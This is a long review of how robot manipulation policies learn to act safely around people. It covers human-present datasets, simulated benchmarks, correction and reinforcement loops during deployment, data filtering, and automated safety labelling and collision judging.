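In an early version of HABIT's Waste Sorting, the operators stopped the arms in place and waited when the partner approached. The policy trained on those recordings frequently collided with the partner, even though stopping looks polite and safe to a person watching. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back, and the next policy learned to move out of the way.

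Both sets of recordings included people, so having a person in the room was not enough by itself. Song and colleagues therefore credit their gains to the whole collection method. They noticed this during development, though, and give no trial counts for it.

A pause is hard to copy, probably because policies predict movements in chunks. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related fault in robots that hand tools and parts to a person assembling furniture or a radio. Although a person was present in every demonstration, the trained robot sometimes offered the object before anyone had reached for it.

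Xu and colleagues recorded ten steps per second and had the policy predict 16 steps at a time, which is 1.6 seconds of movement. If the operator responds as soon as the person holds out a hand, the correct prediction for an image recorded one second earlier is a second of waiting followed by 0.6 seconds of reaching towards the person. The policy therefore learns that an image of someone still at work can go with a movement towards them, which Xu and colleagues call "action leakage".

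The same thing could happen at the end of a pause, when the partner's arm is still in view but the chunk already contains the robot's next move into that space. A retreat is easier to learn than a pause because the policy has a large, distinct movement to copy. A robot arm that has pulled back 20 centimetres can also start again slightly too early without hitting anyone. This explanation is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

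Robots can execute less of each chunk before they look again. Song and colleagues carried out only the first four steps of each prediction. Xu and colleagues note that shortening the chunk reduces false starts but doesn't eliminate them, and can make the movement less smooth. Their policies caused no collisions with anyone during handovers in 40 runs of the chair-assembly task, so acting too early does not necessarily cause harm. But the person was seated and expecting a tool. Someone who isn't expecting it could be startled by a screwdriver coming towards them, or move into its path.

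HABIT's pointing tasks had a similar fault, and a change in the recordings fixed it. In early recordings, the partner pointed immediately after the instruction, and the policy learned to start moving before any gesture. After the team varied this delay, the policy waited steadily for gestures that came up to four minutes late, although no delay in the training data exceeded 30 seconds.

A developer who wants a cautious robot therefore has to define caution as a specific movement and make sure operators perform it every time, because an instruction like "be careful around people" is too vague to produce consistent recordings. The right movement depends on the place. HABIT's arms are bolted to a frame with nobody behind them, so pulling back is always safe. A wheeled robot that backs away from an adult could run into a toddler behind it, and a robot holding a pan of hot soup may do better to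 stay still.

Researchers can also record bad behaviour on purpose. NavWareSet (2026), a dataset about robots moving among pedestrians, contains both considerate and inconsiderate driving from matched starting positions, according to the software company Voxel51. This lets researchers compare how people respond to each. HABIT rightly includes no deliberately inconsiderate behaviour, because an arm that behaves badly at a table could hurt the partner.

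### Do developers have to choose?

Training on both kinds of recording worked better than training on either alone. Song and colleagues trained a third version of π0.5 on HABIT and robot-only data together for Waste Sorting and Food Storage, without any extra training steps. It had the highest success rate both with a person at the table and without one. In Food Storage, the policy trained only on HABIT waited for someone to point even when nobody was there, so a robot trained only on recordings with people may fail when it has to work alone.

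This eases the conflict with privacy. A developer could combine many recordings of empty rooms with a smaller set of recordings of people who have agreed to take part. The recordings may not even need recognisable faces. When Song and colleagues retrained π0.5 on footage with the faces blurred, success on each of the six tasks changed by no more than one trial in 20. The policy needs footage of the body, especially the arms, and blurring a face leaves those visible.

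The benefit also carried over to new tasks. In a separate experiment, the team trained π0.5 on recordings of 41 HABIT tasks, then gave it demonstrations of a task it had not seen. For Waste Sorting, 50 demonstrations worked as well as 200 without the earlier training. For Shelf Cleaning, 100 demonstrations gave 60% success, while a policy without the earlier training did not get past 45% even with 200.

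In those experiments, the later demonstrations also included a partner. A business that buys a robot might well record its own task in an empty storeroom after closing time and fine-tune the policy on that. It is unknown whether the robot would still yield to people afterward, and Song and colleagues list this as future work. It may be the most practical open question in the paper, because the customer's data could change the robot's behavior after the seller had carefully tested it around people.

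Egocentric video only partly makes up for the shortage. People wearing cameras at work pass others all day, but privacy editing has removed many of these moments from the published HubEgo-100K footage. The remaining footage shows how a human body moves near others, which is not always how a robot arm should move.

### HARP-Bench and the most successful policy

Simulated people have no privacy to lose and no bones to break. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, set up 37 tabletop tasks in a simulator, each with an animated person, or avatar, who does something while the robot works. They sort this activity into four kinds:

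- In Cueing, the avatar's behaviour shows what the robot should do, as when someone carries a plate to a closed microwave.
- In Contribution, the avatar does part of the job, so the robot has to do only the rest.
- In Interruption, the avatar picks up an object just as the robot is about to use it, and the robot must wait for it to come back.
- In Co-presence, the avatar does unrelated work nearby.

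The simulator calculates the distance between the robot and the avatar at every step, which gives three safety measures: the share of episodes with a collision, the closest approach in each episode, and the share of time the robot spends within 10 centimetres of the avatar. Any collision makes the episode a failure.

Zhou and colleagues trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task, all with an avatar present, and tested each policy on 100 new episodes per task. They also ran two versions of a conventional planning program that had the exact position of every object. Only one version also received the avatar's position and actions.

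| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest approach | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with data on the avatar | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Planner without data on the avatar | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

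The second planner illustrates how a skilled robot can behave when it has no information about people. It can do nearly every task, but it hit the avatar in three out of ten episodes. The first planner's results show that those collisions were avoidable.

Among the trained policies, π0, an earlier model from the company behind π0.5, completed the most tasks but hit the avatar twice as often as ACT, a smaller model that learns only by imitation. Each policy was tested in 3,700 episodes, so chance in the sampling does not explain the difference, but chance in the training could, because the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

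A robot can avoid collisions by doing very little, so ACT's lower collision count doesn't necessarily make it safer than π0. Both had roughly one collision for every successful episode. But a robot that achieves less doesn't always collide less, since SmolVLA had the fewest successes and the most collisions. A buyer would need to see both the success and collision figures.

The four kinds of activity also differ in how well they test safety. In Co-presence, the planner that had no data on the avatar succeeded in 97% of episodes. Since a collision counts as a failure, it hit the avatar in at most 3% of them, even though it made no attempt to avoid anyone. The avatar must rarely have been in the way. Success in Co-presence is therefore weak evidence that a policy can avoid people, even though this condition, with someone busy nearby, sounds most like an ordinary home.

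Zhou and colleagues then trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, once with demonstrations from an empty scene and once with the same number of demonstrations that included the avatar. Including the avatar raised the success rate around it from 10% to 15% and barely changed the success rate without it (42% and 41%). They report only success rates for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

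They also tested one family of tasks, putting objects in a bin, on a real arm, with 30 trials per setting. All of the policies had learned from simulated demonstrations. The policy trained without people succeeded in 40% of trials when it worked alone, in 13% when a person did part of the job, and in none when a person picked up the object it needed. Training with the avatar raised the 13% to 33%, a difference of six trials that could plausibly be due to chance, and left the zero unchanged. The setup could not measure the distance between robot and person precisely, so the real-world test provides no evidence about safety.

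*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second simulated benchmark, found the same weakness. It trained three policies on 50 examples per task, all with a simulated person. The best success rate was 53% when the person gave instructions by gesture or example, and 50% when the person and robot worked together. When the person intruded on the task, the policies often continued with their original plan, and each succeeded only 10% of the time.

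Liu and colleagues added simulated examples to 20 real demonstrations per task, which raised a small physical robot arm's success from 3 to 13 of 30 trials. In the task where a person interfered, success rose from 0 to 4 of 10 trials. These results are more encouraging than the one from HARP-Bench, possibly because the training included real demonstrations. But the policy trained with simulated examples also had more data in total, so the gain could have come partly from the amount of data.

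None of the simulated people behave quite like real ones. HARP-Bench's avatars follow scripts built from recorded human motion and don't adapt to the robot as it moves, whereas a real person might flinch, step back or grab the object first. Zhou and colleagues state that safety in their simulator is not evidence that a robot is safe to deploy.

### Children, pets, wheelchair users and people lying down

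HABIT records about ten full-time employees, recruited and trained for the work, at one workstation in one room. They know what the robot is about to do. Song and colleagues also tested the policies with people who were not in the training data, ranging from 162 centimetres and 57 kilograms to 170 centimetres and 120 kilograms. The average success of π0.5 over the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 64.2% with these people, and to 65.0% with new colours of clothing. Most of the extra failures were fumbled objects. The policies still yielded well, but they misread pointing more often when the person was unfamiliar.

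Avoiding two people at once was slightly harder than avoiding one. In Waste Sorting, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters with a pair of partners, and both collisions happened when both partners moved at the same time. HABIT contains no recordings with two partners, although a family kitchen often has two people in it at once.

All of these people were adults who could stand at a table. No published dataset for training robot arms appears to include children, pets, wheelchair users or people lying down. HARP-Bench uses 46 models to vary how its avatars look, but it does not report results by age, size or posture. Cui and colleagues tested simulated hands without the rest of the person.

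The closest data come from other kinds of robot research. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) introduced camera and depth recordings of 15 people lying on the floor in two environments. These recordings can help a patrolling robot recognise that someone has fallen, but they contain no examples of how a robot arm should move near that person.

We can therefore only infer how badly a policy would do around these groups. At HABIT's 75-centimetre table, a three-year-old's head would be just above the surface, where the grippers work and the recordings show only adults' hands and forearms. A wheelchair user sits lower than the standing partners and cannot move aside as quickly. A cat on the counter does not look like a human arm, so a policy might treat it as an object to reach past or pick up.

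Members of the public have noticed the gap too. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports on community discussions about robots meant to support people's wellbeing. Participants worried about children's safety and asked for tests on a wide cross-section of people.

Collecting such data is hard. HABIT's best recordings come from moments when the robot was about to hit someone and the operator pulled it back, and no responsible researcher would stage that with a toddler. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends that tests of dangerous failures begin in simulation and move on to harmless substitutes, with someone independent ready to stop the robot. Researchers could start with simulated children and then use a child-sized dummy as the substitute.

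The same paper warns against treating measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about injury. Distance isn't direct evidence either. HARP-Bench's 10-centimetre threshold is a convention chosen by its makers, and it is the same for an adult's elbow as for any part of a smaller, more fragile body. A dataset that included children would need different limits, and someone would have to set them before the operators started recording.

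## What changes when robots learn from their own work for customers?

Data recorded during deployment can capture hazards that staged recordings leave out, as well as the robot's own mistakes. *RoboPrompt* (2026) describes a cycle in which robots fail because their training data lack variety, and these failures keep them out of real workplaces, so they collect little new data. One way to break this cycle is to deploy an imperfect robot with a person ready to step in.

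Customers may pay for the recording session. Tau Robotics, a startup in San Francisco, sells home cleanings by humanoid robots that people steer remotely. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the company uses the data to train policies that should later control the robots without human operators.

### Why small errors add up

A policy trained by behaviour cloning tends to drift, because each small error can take it further from anything the demonstrators recorded. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this drift can cost. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that something is wrong at that step. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the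 demonstrator, measured in the demonstrator's situations. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. The square appears because the policy can make its first error at any of T steps, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the developer adds these examples to the dataset and trains again. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

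$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is an error rate measured in situations the policies themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward, and O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T.

A task of 300 steps lasts 30 seconds at ten decisions per second. With an error rate of 0.001, the first bound allows an extra cost of 300² × 0.001 = 90, as if almost a third of the steps had gone wrong. The second allows 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, if u is 1 and we ignore the constant. A policy with this error rate has about a 26% chance of making at least one error during the task, and the two bounds differ in how much extra cost can follow from that error.

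Both numbers are upper bounds, and most policies will do better than the first. The assumptions behind them matter more for safety. The factor u stays small only if the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a person picks up a dropped towel. If recovery takes longer or is impossible, as with a scald, u can be as large as T, which brings the second bound back up to 90. The bounds also limit only the average cost, so they do little to rule out rare, severe accidents. And both take the demonstrator's own cost as their baseline, so a policy can meet them and still reach across a lit hob as the demonstrator did.

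DAgger also requires letting a faulty policy act. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a policy's mistakes could not hurt anyone.

### One correction, step by step

In DAgger's original form, the expert labels every situation. With real robots, a person usually watches and decides when to take over. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, describe such a loop for two-armed household robots:

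1. Several robots carry out complete tasks with the same policy.
2. When a robot fails or needs help, a person takes control, corrects or finishes the current part of the task, and hands control back. The robot does not start again.
3. The software saves the person's movements as a new demonstration, attaches the instruction for that part of the task, and marks which stretches the policy controlled.
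4. The developers retrain the policy on equal numbers of corrections and ordinary demonstrations, so that it doesn't lose the skills it already has.

Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, says its remote specialists take over for only 5 to 10 seconds (Jungco, 2026, *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*). The specialists see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists.

Xu and colleagues started from 1,500 hours of demonstrations. About 530 hours came from teleoperated robots and about 1,000 from handheld grippers, which more than 100 people used to fold clothes in over 200 households. A policy trained on 30 hours of clothes folding succeeded in 34% of trials and one trained on 120 hours in 84%, but one trained on 160 hours did no better, at 82%.

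The team then took a policy that had learned ten parts of household tasks and folded clothes successfully 58% of the time. Three rounds of corrections raised its success rate to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures came from situations that further demonstrations would not have covered. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the 58% policy on an equal amount of ordinary demonstrations. The trials took place in test environments instead of customers' homes, and the team reported no measure of damage or danger.

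The team's formula for dividing up the correction data shows how safety can be left out of such a loop. Each part of the task receives at least 5% of the corrections, and the rest goes mostly to the parts that fail often. Suppose a robot has ten parts to learn, nine with a 95% success rate and one with 45%. The weak part gets 25% of the corrections and each of the others about 8%. If the robot completes one of those nine parts by swinging its arm close to people's faces, that part still gets only about 8%, because the formula depends on success alone.

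### π∗0.6 and π0.7

Corrections show what a person would do, but the robot also produces many hours of work without help, some of it good and some bad. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, use both. They work at Physical Intelligence, and their method, RECAP, adds reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by means of a score for its own attempts. The score at step t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

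where C_fail is a large penalty. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images. For a success, this is minus the number of steps left. The software then calculates each movement's "advantage", which compares the robot's progress with what the value function expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Fifty steps take one second. If the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 a second later, the robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is +50. The software marks a movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team generally set so that about 40% of the policy's own attempts qualified. The policy trains on all the data along with these marks. When it runs, its instruction includes the mark "positive", so it produces the kind of movement that was marked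 positive in training.

Human corrections always count as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that a human takeover disrupts the task and that even experts vary in quality.

For making espresso, the team collected 414 episodes in which the robot worked alone and 429 with corrections. For folding varied laundry, the numbers were 450 and 287. After the policy learned from its own work, it completed more than twice as many of these tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

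In the T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds of 300 episodes each raised successes per hour by 50% without any human corrections. In box assembly, the rate fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. An update can therefore make a robot temporarily worse. This matters in a home because, according to Jungco, Weave's robots receive weekly updates.

In another experiment, the policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the team counted this as a failure and ran two more rounds. The new policy succeeded 97% of the time. This is encouraging for safety, because a developer could presumably remove an unsafe habit in the same way, as long as someone marks it as a failure. It is less clear which part of the method fixed the collar, because the main text attributes the fix to reinforcement learning without corrections, while the appendix lists more than 600 correction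 episodes for this experiment.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) later trained one general policy on demonstrations, interventions and the logs of earlier policies, including failures. Labels give each episode's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake at a given moment. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that these labels let developers keep poor episodes that would otherwise risk teaching the robot to work badly. The general policy matched the specialised π∗0.6 policies and was faster at varied laundry and box assembly. Versions trained without the robots' own runs, or without the labels, did worse on every task in this comparison, especially in speed.

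When π0.7 runs, its instruction specifies top quality, no mistakes, and a duration that only about 15% of the recorded episodes matched or beat. Ai and colleagues give failing to grasp an object and doing the wrong part of the task as examples of mistakes. An annotator might give a reckless episode a low quality score, but the published definition of quality, "task execution quality", does not require this.

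### What the loop can teach wrongly

People often take over only after something has started to go wrong. For example, a remote operator might take control when a robot carrying a hot pan towards a child is 10 centimetres away. Amin and colleagues' method allows the whole episode into the training data, including the robot's approach. Their value function might score that approach as bad. But it is trained to predict the time to success, and a rescued episode can still end in success a few seconds later, so the approach could be scored as normal work. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and none of these studies tested it.

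Xu and colleagues' software separates the robot's movements from the person's, so developers can train only on the person's rescue. But the rescue begins with the pan 10 centimetres from the child. It teaches the policy to back away from there, and contains no example of keeping the pan further away in the first place.

The original mistake may lie even further back. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. *OopsieRecover* (2026) notes that a takeover gives only partial evidence of what prompted it. In its method, the person also describes the intended behaviour, and a vision-language model then proposes explanations.

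*BEE* (2026) addresses the uneven quality of people's corrections. It predicts how consistently people would correct each dimension of a movement and keeps the policy close to their corrections only where they agree. However, this can't reveal errors that people share, such as all reacting too late.

Near misses that nobody marks can become more common when the score rewards speed. In the earlier example, an arm passes too close to a person in 300 of 1,000 encounters. Suppose these passes are the fastest, nobody takes over, and every episode counts as a success. If the fastest 40% count as positive, the positive examples are 300 close passes and 100 safe ones. A policy that copies them faithfully will pass too close 75% of the time instead of 30%. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues lowered the share of positive examples to about 10% to make the policy faster. With that threshold,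 every positive example here would be a close pass.

Real encounters will be harder to categorize. The penalty for failure discourages recklessness when harm counts as failure. An espresso trial, for example, counted as a failure if the robot spilled the coffee. For the penalty to discourage robots from passing too close to people, that would also have to count as a failure, and someone would have to notice it.

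Problems may get harder to notice as robots improve. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for the T-shirt and shorts task because the policy was nearly as fast as their expert operators, which made it difficult to step in. A remote operator who sees only what the head and wrist cameras show can also miss a person standing behind the robot.

Residents may unintentionally hide a robot's faults by adapting to it. After a few weeks, a family might move the glasses off the counter, shut the dog in another room and stand back while the arm works. Takeovers then become rarer even if the policy hasn't changed, and the developer may mistake the decline for progress. The new recordings also contain fewer people, so the policy has fewer examples of how to behave around them. The fault reappears when a guest who doesn't know the routine reaches across the counter. The studies described here did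 not measure this effect. Developers could look for it by testing the same policy with people who are new to the robot.

### Who bears the risk while the robot improves?

A robot that learns from its own work has to make some mistakes while working. Amin and colleagues rely partly on randomness in the policy's movements to discover better ways of doing a task. A bad attempt in a laboratory may crumple a shirt. When robots learn in homes, the first customers are exposed to these experiments, while the developer and later customers get the improved robot. Bystanders also bear some of the risk and may not benefit.

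In one small example, a reporter booked a robot cleaning from Tau Robotics for $30 without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The company blamed overheated equipment on the remote operator's side and did not charge for the visit. On a second visit, Newsroom America reports, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. This is one customer's experience, and the company had done only a couple of hundred cleanings. But people were steering the robots for much of the work, so later policies may train on these mistakes as demonstrations unless someone removes them from the recordings.

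Developers can take on more of the risk themselves by testing robots in homes they rent. The robotics company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model on tidying, making beds and folding towels. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that Figure had collected no data in these homes and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. This rule is stricter than a plain success label, which could count a rescued trial as a success. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). That success rate doesn't show whether a trial failed because a towel was badly folded or because someone had to stop the robot.

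Companies with robots at customers' sites disclose less about danger than about productivity. In a joint account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave says that adding its own data to the model's early training halved takeovers per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Weave says its specialists take over when needed to get presentable folds, so the drop is good evidence that the robot folds more neatly but only weak evidence that it is safer.

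In the same account, the warehouse robotics company Ultra reports a full shift of packing orders at "96.4% autonomy". If that figure is a share of working time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. At ten seconds per takeover, that would be roughly 100 takeovers. Ultra says these takeovers also supply data for the next model. It does not say how many prevented damage or injury.

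Basic usage figures can be hard to interpret. Weave claimed that its robots had spent more than 2,000 hours folding laundry for customers since its launch, and that they folded over 1,000 pounds a week. A New Atlas reporter calculated that this was not much and asked the company for more information. Without the number of robots, the hours each one worked and the reasons for each takeover, customers can't calculate how often a robot needs rescuing from a dangerous situation.

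More companies will soon be training robots on data from the robots' own work. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets outside developers upload their own data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. Each developer will have to decide what counts as a failure, including whether a near miss does.

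## Can filtering and labelling make the data safer?

Developers have to find near misses before they can keep them out of a training set, but most of the checks they run on robot data are for failed, idle or mislabelled episodes.

### What a typical filter removes

Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* how they prepared the training data for an openly published VLA. They kept the successful DROID episodes that had a valid written instruction, and used information published alongside DROID to cut stretches where the robot was idle. A vision-language model then rewrote the instructions to make them more accurate and varied.

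The filtered set contains 74,604 of DROID's roughly 76,000 successful episodes. Apart from failures and pauses, the filter removed very little, and none of its criteria concerns danger. An episode in which the arm knocks over a glass but finishes the task would pass every stage.

For a cheaper type of robot arm, the team used 1,222 public datasets from 377 contributors, containing 38,059 episodes. Such data often has placeholder instructions such as "lerobot_test". Software checked the files and licences and excluded datasets made for evaluation. The last check used TOPReward, which scores a video by a vision-language model's confidence that it shows the completed task. A dataset passed if the average score of three sampled episodes was high enough.

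Checking three episodes can catch a contributor whose recordings are mostly bad, but it is likely to miss one whose recordings are only occasionally unsafe. If one episode in ten is unsafe, three random episodes will all be safe 73% of the time (0.9³), so even a judge that recognised danger perfectly would usually let that contributor's data through.

### Choosing demonstrations by their effect on success

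Other methods score each demonstration automatically and keep the highest-scoring ones. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, including several for choosing training data. The table lists five of these, with the last column inferred from each scoring rule.

| Method | What it favours | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DemInf | Actions that follow predictably from what the robot observes | Keeps a close pass that operators make every time |
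| RINSE | Smooth movement | Marks down an abrupt retreat from a hand |
| SCIZOR | Progress on the task, without repeating other data | Cuts a stretch in which the arm backs away |
| Demo-SCORE | Resemblance to a policy's successful attempts | Keeps a success that broke a glass |
| DataMIL | Estimated contribution to the trained policy's performance | Keeps a careless episode that helps the robot finish |

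*CUPID*, the influence-function method that could in principle trace an accident to its demonstrations, also selects data to improve task performance. It removes demonstrations that lower the policy's expected score, or picks new ones that would raise it. On a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data matched the best published results. A developer who discards two-thirds of a dataset this way is making a major decision about how the robot will behave, based on a score that can be the same for careful and careless successes.

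According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), scoring a full dataset this way also takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the scores can be noisy if the developer has only a few trial runs.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions differently, scoring each recorded moment by how much it helps the policy predict demonstrations held back from training. The score counts only the held-back moment that the recorded moment helps predict most. The published method uses held-back demonstrations to measure task performance, but it suggests a simple way to select for safety by holding back demonstrations in which people work carefully around bystanders and keeping the training examples that help predict them.

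*TUCO* (October 2026) includes an overview of the field that cites about two dozen papers. The criteria it lists include task progress, smoothness, variety and effect on success, but not whether the robot broke a safety rule. The closest to a safety criterion is a method that focuses on moments of contact.

Keeping only successful episodes probably removes some dangerous behaviour, since failed attempts include drops and collisions, but it leaves in episodes where the robot finishes the job dangerously. Wan and colleagues report that across benchmarks that measure safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer, so developers can't rely on a success filter to select for safety too.

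### Do idle-frame filters delete waiting?

Filtering out idle time may also remove the moments when a robot waits for someone to get out of the way. Fang and colleagues kept only stretches of continuous activity lasting at least a second, and they describe no exception for waiting. If an arm stopped for ten seconds while a child walked past, their filter would presumably delete most of the pause. The remaining frames would show the arm moving before the child arrived and again after the child left. This is an inference, since no study appears to have compared policies trained with and without such pauses.

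It makes sense to cut idle frames because operators stop to think or adjust their controls, and a policy that copies those stops may freeze for no reason. DROID also contains few people, so this filter probably removed few pauses made out of courtesy. The same filter could do much more damage to deployment data or to HABIT, where the robot learned from idle frames to wait for someone to point.

The filter would keep a retreat because the arm is moving. HABIT's policies failed to learn to avoid people when trained on pauses but learned it when trained on retreats, so deleting pauses may do less harm than it seems. But after retreating, the arm also needs to stay back until the person has finished, and the filter would delete the waiting.

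One solution is to keep idle frames whenever a person is in view. Rules for operators need a similar exception. Fang and colleagues recorded 720 hours of data with two-armed robots, under a protocol that limited how long the robot could stay idle. An operator who waited for a colleague could have broken that limit.

### A written rule as a step-by-step check

*MANIGUARD* shows how software can produce safety labels, at least in a simulator. Its 200 household tasks fall into six groups, and each group has written safety rules. When handling a jar, for example, the robot must leave it on the table until the lid is closed, and must never drop it or tip it over. In logical notation, the rule is

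$$\varphi = \big(\text{on}(\text{jar},\text{table})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}(\text{jar})\big)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\text{intact}(\text{jar})$$

**W** means that the condition on its left must hold until the one on its right becomes true, **G** means "always", and ∧ means "and". The simulator uses the angle of the lid's hinge to determine whether the jar is closed, and treats the jar as intact if it has neither fallen to the floor nor tilted more than 30 degrees.

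Software converts each half of the rule into a small program called an automaton, which is always in one of a few states. For the first half, the states could be "waiting", "released" and "violated". The program starts in "waiting" and updates at every step of the simulation:

1. While the jar is open and on the table, the program stays in "waiting".
2. If the lid closes, it moves to "released", and the robot may now lift the jar.
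3. If the jar leaves the table while open, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

A second automaton checks that the jar stays intact. Together, the two automata label every step and show which part of the rule the robot broke and when. The simulation continues after a violation, so a robot can break the rule and still receive a success label.

The team ran more than 23,000 trials. After training on the benchmark's own demonstrations, four VLAs broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful trials. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, each completed about 32% of the standard tasks, but π0 broke a rule in 24% of all its trials and π0.5 in 17.5%.

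### What training on safe demonstrations improved

A planning program produced the 8,000 demonstrations for this training, 40 for each task. Software discarded any that failed the task or broke its rule. The policies completed almost no tasks before training on the demonstrations, and afterwards completed between 7.5% and 29.8% without breaking a rule.

The untrained policies looked safe in 78% to 83% of trials, mostly because they often touched nothing. *MANIGUARD* therefore also measures safety in just the trials where the robot touched a task-relevant object. Before training, π0.5 touched such an object in 41% of trials and broke a rule in 54% of those. After training, it touched one in 84% of trials and broke a rule in 21% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all trials with a violation, which fell from about 22% to 17.5%.

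That share rose from about 17% to 24% for π0 and to 37% for a smaller model, SmolVLA, even though both broke rules less often in trials where they touched something. A more capable robot attempts more, so it can cause more accidents in total even if each attempt is safer.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety check. The policies used for comparison had not been trained on these tasks, and training them on ordinary successful demonstrations might also have made them steadier. A fairer test would be to train a second set of policies on the same number of demonstrations without removing the unsafe ones.

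More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the remaining gap. The team trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task for two groups of tasks. In the first group, which involved taking an object from a crowded table, the policy never broke a rule, and extra demonstrations helped it finish. In the second, which involved putting an object in a drawer without knocking anything over, it almost never finished safely, however many demonstrations it had.

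The paper suggests that drawer tasks need different data, such as near-failures and recoveries. In the released demonstrations, the robot always completes the task without breaking a rule. The policy may therefore have no example of what to do when the drawer is about to push something over. The step-by-step labels were used only to choose which demonstrations to keep, so the training was still plain imitation.

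Writing the rule into the instruction during training and testing had mixed results. Among trials where π0.5 touched something, the share without a violation rose from 61% to 74% in the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% in tasks with stacked objects.

It is also unclear how well the simulated violation rates carry over to real robots. The team compared simulated and physical trials in 12 matched settings, running 30 of each per setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The same kinds of accident happened on the real arm, but the simulator didn't predict how often. The rules also cover only objects, such as jars, food and crockery, so a policy could pass every check and still hit someone.

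### Automatic judges for real recordings

In a real kitchen, a developer has to detect a tilted jar from camera images and the robot's own readings, because there is no simulator tracking the jar. The developer might use a vision-language model to find the dangerous moments.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested how well three vision-language models recognise collisions. The test used a simulation of a mobile robot sharing a home with a person, and the simulator recorded every contact. For each clip, the models were given images from three moments and had to classify the robot as safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. The 450 clips were divided equally between the three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

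OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 58% with four camera views. A human expert scored 75% on a subset of the same clips with the same views. On average across models and image types, the models identified 39% of collisions with a person and only 21% of collisions with furniture or walls. They also labelled 24% of the clearly safe clips as collisions, so a flag from one of them would be weak evidence that the robot had hit the furniture.

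In a second test, the models had to warn of collisions that were about to happen. Given four views, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised false alarms in 74% and 70% of near misses, where the person was close but the robot was not about to hit anything. The expert did so in 22%. Google's robotics model raised fewer false alarms, at 34%, but was no better overall at distinguishing between the outcomes.

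A developer may still want to flag some of these near misses. The benchmark counts it as a near miss when a person is within 1.5 metres of the robot, which includes both an arm narrowly missing someone's face and a robot passing at a comfortable distance. Finding only the first kind would require labels for distance and speed as well as contact.

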